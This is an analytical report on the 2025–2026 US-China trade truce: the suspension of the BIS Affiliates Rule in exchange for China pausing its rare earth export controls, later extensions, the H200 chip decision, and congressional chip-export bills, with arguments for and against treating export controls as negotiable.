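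The White House fact sheet of 1 November gave 10 November as the start of the US suspension. MOFCOM suspended its notices on 7 November, one day before four of them were due to take effect. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November, six weeks after it took effect.

### What each side suspended and kept

The US stay covered the whole Affiliates Rule in every country. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) does not mention China or the Busan meeting. Subsidiaries of listed Russian companies got the same relief as those of listed Chinese companies, although suppliers still had to follow other controls on Russia and the Treasury's 50 percent rule. BIS gave no reason for the stay and said only that it would continue to evaluate the US interests involved.

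The BIS document contained one set of amendments that removed the rule on 10 November 2025 and another that restored it on 10 November 2026. The rule would therefore return automatically unless officials acted to extend the suspension.

The United States also suspended its port fees on Chinese ships and cut some tariffs. It kept the Entity List, its controls on advanced chips, and its power to list any subsidiary by name.

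China suspended all six October notices for every country. It also suspended port fees on US-linked ships and measures against some named American companies. Separately, it paused a 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept its ban on dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times.

China also kept the licensing system it had introduced in April 2025, as China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) explains. This system affected supplies more than the October notices, which had barely begun to apply. An analysis published by WITA, a trade association in Washington, found that China's earlier controls on gallium, germanium and graphite had modest effects on American imports, while the April controls on rare earths had a much larger effect. Gunter said that European customers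 generally received licences for "just enough" material, delivered just in time, so they could not build up stocks.

The Busan agreement therefore spared manufacturers a second round of restrictions, but they still depended on MOFCOM's licensing decisions under the first. The White House said that China had also agreed to issue general licences for the metals on the April list, which could have made regular shipments much easier. China had not confirmed this when China Briefing reported on the arrangement. A year later, the suspension still did not cover the separate mineral controls, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026).

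### The extension to January 2027

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the second meeting, in Washington in September, they agreed to extend the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. MOFCOM said the extension would give companies a "relatively stable and predictable policy environment", according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The two governments also proposed a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts, but had not finalised it by early November.

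Both governments put the extension into law on 9 November, the day before the truce was due to expire. BIS extended its stay of the Affiliates Rule, and MOFCOM and China's customs agency extended their suspension of all six October notices. China also extended its suspension of port fees, a 24 percent tariff on US goods, and measures against 27 American firms, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

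Tariffs could still upset the arrangement. American courts had struck down some of the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and his administration planned to replace them using a different law. China's tariff commission warned that it would watch what the United States did and might adjust its countermeasures.

The United States added further export controls during the truce. BIS issued its rule on advanced chips and remote computing on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. There the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that they reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (*Trump-Xi-Putin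 Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). Analysts told Reuters that Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had strengthened his position (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, AsiaOne, 2026).

On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. This part of the truce will therefore last 17 days longer than the rest unless the governments change the dates again.

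Without another extension, the October notices and the Affiliates Rule will both return in January. Global Trade Alert lists 11 January as the start date for Notice No. 61, when the notice's clauses on foreign-made goods would apply for the first time. BIS wrote in one place that its suspension runs "through" 10 January and in another that it runs "until" 10 January. In the 2025 stay, the date after "until" was the last day of the suspension, so the Affiliates Rule would probably also return on 11 January.

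## Should export controls be open to negotiation?

By 10 January 2027, the United States has to decide again whether to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its October controls. Many members of Congress and some former officials think security controls should not be part of such a deal. Trump's negotiators think they can be, if China gives up something just as important. Nvidia and some of Trump's advisers want to loosen chip controls because they think sales might keep China dependent on American technology, a reason that has little to do with bargaining.

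### Who holds which view

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Democrats take a similar position. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to pressure Trump, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren wants the United States to stop sending China chips and chipmaking equipment, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

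Former officials have objected too. In July 2025, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and others wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking the administration to reverse its decision on Nvidia's H20 chip. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

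Most of these people object to weak controls whether or not the United States gets anything in return. Moolenaar's line is also about the most advanced chips, while the Affiliates Rule matters more for ordinary goods. So some of them might have accepted the exchange at Busan.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most open about trading export controls. When Nvidia got permission to resume H20 sales in July 2025, he called the restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. But at the September talks in Madrid, which covered TikTok's future, he said the United States would not "sacrifice national security for a social media app". Six weeks later he had negotiated a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Trading the rule for rare earths is consistent with his Madrid statement if rare earths are a matter of national security and TikTok isn't.

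Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had hoped for a deal that left the Affiliates Rule in force. Trump decides what China can buy based on how advanced the chip is. He said after Busan that China could not have Nvidia's best processors, and the next month he approved the sale of some one generation older.

It is hard to say whether the United States and China made equal concessions at Busan. The American rule was already in force, while most of China's notices had not yet taken effect but could have delayed production at factories in many countries.

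Lutnick argued for selling chips to China in July 2025, telling CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that sales would stop Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, called the chip controls a failure. If they are right, lifting a chip control doesn't hurt the United States, and China shouldn't have to give up anything in return. The results so far are not encouraging. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the more powerful H200 under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

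### The case against trading

BIS justified the Affiliates Rule by the risk that subsidiaries would divert American goods to their blacklisted parents. Nothing the two governments agreed at Busan reduced that risk, so if the United States needed the rule in September 2025, it presumably still needed it in November.

The best reply is that a shortage of rare earths is also a security problem, since missiles and fighter jets contain them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS cites as its authority for the stay, also lets the government restrict exports to further foreign policy as well as to protect national security, and directs it to consider the effect on the American economy.

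This reply would be stronger if the United States had obtained rare earths for its weapons makers. But China kept its ban on dual-use exports to American military users, so the Busan deal mainly benefited carmakers and other civilian manufacturers.

Bargaining over export controls also makes it harder to persuade allies to adopt them. The United States asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking equipment because it considers them dangerous, which is harder to ask if it might drop its own restrictions for a good enough offer. The Netherlands already has some reason to be wary. It intervened at Nexperia partly because of the Affiliates Rule, and the dispute continued after the United States suspended the rule.

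Another objection is that concessions encourage China to make threats. China restricted rare earth exports in April, before the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, and announced more controls in October, before the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that threatening to restrict exports wins concessions.

Chinese officials could have concluded that their export restrictions worked even without a US concession, since the April restrictions had already stopped some car factories. Refusing to concede would not have removed that leverage, and would have deterred China only if the United States could bear a shortage for longer than China could bear the American response. Bessent is betting that the leverage will fade as other countries build their own supply. If he is right, a temporary concession while they build is sensible. If the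 new refineries arrive late, the United States will face the same demand again with less to offer.

The third worry is that the suspension, which will have lasted 14 months by January, gives a listed company enough time to sell its stakes down to 49 percent or have its subsidiaries buy several years of spare parts.

It is hard to know how many have done this. A sale to an unlisted subsidiary often needs no licence, so BIS receives no application describing what the subsidiary is buying. BIS can still list a subsidiary by name, but a later rule on shipments would not affect American parts the subsidiary has already stockpiled.

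The exchange favoured China on stockpiling. Chinese subsidiaries could order as many uncontrolled American goods as they could pay for. American manufacturers have had the same 14 months to stockpile rare earths, but China's April licensing system makes this hard.

### The case for trading

The United States had no quick substitute for Chinese rare earths, because a refinery or magnet factory takes years to build. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and to support a large new magnet factory. The company planned to open the factory in 2028, too late to supply carmakers during the October 2025 negotiations.

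That explains why the United States had to offer something, but it doesn't explain why it had to suspend the Affiliates Rule when it also had tariffs and port fees to offer. Tariffs are a more natural concession, since their main cost to Americans is economic and lowering them doesn't risk helping a Chinese military laboratory. The United States did cut some tariffs at Busan, and China might not have settled for tariffs alone, since the Affiliates Rule was prominent among its complaints. Even so, critics can fairly ask whether American negotiators tried to get a deal without suspending the rule.

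Defenders also point out that the suspension left BIS free to list any subsidiary by name. In principle, this lets the government keep the most important restrictions and drop only the automatic ones. BIS could start with companies known to supply the Chinese military and leave out those that make civilian goods such as light bulbs.

Listing companies one at a time was slow before the truce, as the two-year wait for Inspur's subsidiaries shows. A truce also makes it harder, because each new listing is a separate decision that China can call a breach. The administration showed early signs of holding back. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the administration had decided against major new export controls on China and had dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone networks.

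In February 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several other measures ahead of a Trump–Xi summit, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations, restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres, and a ban on selling routers made by TP-Link. These measures would have restricted Chinese companies' activities in the United States rather than American exports, but they matter here because they were not part of the published exchange. If the reports are right, the United States conceded more for the truce than the list of suspended measures suggests, and its power to list companies has little effect while officials are reluctant to use it.

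The last argument is that a stay is easy to reverse, which is true legally. BIS extended the suspension in November 2026 without asking for public comment, as the 2018 act allows, and classed the extension as "not significant" for regulatory review. It could presumably end the suspension with as little procedure. If BIS does nothing, the rule will take effect again when the suspension expires.

Politically, letting the suspension expire is harder. If the rule had returned in November 2026, it would have ended the truce in the middle of tariff talks and days before a summit. The two governments will face much the same choice in January. One extension is not much evidence, and its length can support either side. Extending the suspension by two months instead of a year suggests that Washington wanted to keep the option of restoring the rule. But American manufacturers still depend on Chinese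 rare earths, which was why Washington suspended the rule. Until that changes, the United States can restore the rule, but it will face the same pressure that led to the suspension.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. By the measure BIS uses for its chip controls, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which had been part of the summer's bargaining.

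BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials would consider applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The rule also requires independent testing in the United States and limits sales to China in proportion to domestic sales. Senator Jim Banks (2026), an Indiana Republican, credits the rule with adopting the main idea of his earlier bill, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first.

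This was a larger concession on AI than suspending the Affiliates Rule, which had little effect on advanced chips. Trump did not announce anything that China would do in return, so it is a poor example of trading a control for something of equal weight. It fits better with Lutnick's argument for selling, or with a wish for the revenue. It also suggests that if controls are treated as negotiable, officials may get used to giving them up even when nobody has made an offer.

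### The remote-access rule

But the administration tightened export controls in November 2026, while the truce was still in effect. Chinese AI companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries, and BIS issued a rule to restrict this. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the United States sees a high risk of diversion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

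The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in Busan. The rule had extended export restrictions to companies owned 50% or more by listed entities. In return, China suspended the rare earth export controls it had announced on 9 October. The case for negotiating is that the United States relies on Chinese rare earths and gained relief by pausing a rule it could later restore. The case against is that the rule was meant to stop listed companies from evading controls through subsidiaries, and suspending it reopens that route. Trading it away may also encourage China to impose new restrictions to win further concessions.

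In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the remote access rule. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, therefore both negotiated the truce and wrote a new control on China, which came out days before Trump met Xi. Bessent may think that some controls should not be negotiable. Or the United States may have wanted something new to bargain with, as it may have when it issued the Affiliates Rule before Busan. It will be easier to tell which if China offers something in exchange for the new control.

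Beijing objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' "common understandings". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, noted that the threat came close to the date of the summit.

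The summit went ahead anyway, and a week after the threat China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. The extension also keeps stricter checks on certain graphite shipments on hold, according to International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026). So the United States could add a significant chip control during the truce without ending it, at least in the first week. This weakens the case for shelving other measures for fear of upsetting China, as officials reportedly did. But Beijing may prefer to raise the matter when the truce comes up for renewal in January.

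Beijing's statements show that it now judges new American controls by whether they fit the leaders' agreement. China regards the remote-access rule as part of the same negotiation, though the United States may regard it as a separate security matter. The United States encouraged China's view when it included a security control in the exchange at Busan.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. It came close in 2025, when the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have put American customers first. Lawmakers left the bill out of the final defence act after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

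Trump's H200 decision gave the idea new support. On 19 December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would have Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. His draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

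By July 2026, senators planned to put a version of the bill into the annual defence act, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Banks's website, reported that Mast's committee had advanced versions of all three with significant bipartisan support. The Chinese embassy said it firmly rejected "negative content about China" in the legislation (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In August, three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders to pass the bills (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

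Faisal describes what the bills would do as of early December:

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restricts remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
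| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment; gives allies 150 days to align their own controls |

Negotiators softened the last of these. Equipment makers such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so as in an earlier version.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. He had not signalled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add the bills to the defence act, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the act. Trump could veto it, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century,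 and overrode his veto of one in January 2021.

At a hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also appeared to have changed his mind about the legislation. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the earlier bill and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

The ban on Blackwell-level chips would do the most to limit bargaining. Trump could not offer them to Xi, and Xi would have little reason to ask. This can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the president has no power to offer the chips. But it would also prevent the United States from trading them in an emergency, even for something it badly needed. After 18 months, the chips could become negotiable again.

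The 30-day review would probably do less. If it follows the arms-sale procedure, Congress would have to pass a resolution to stop a licence, and the president could veto it. Congress has never blocked an arms sale in this way. Banks says the bill also writes the H200 rule into law. That would stop a president from loosening the rule without Congress, but Congress would also be approving the sales that prompted the bill. According to Lawfare, some critics would prefer a ban on all AI chip exports to China.

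As Faisal describes them, none of the three bills deals with the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, so Trump will still be able to trade the Affiliates Rule in negotiations even if all three become law before January.
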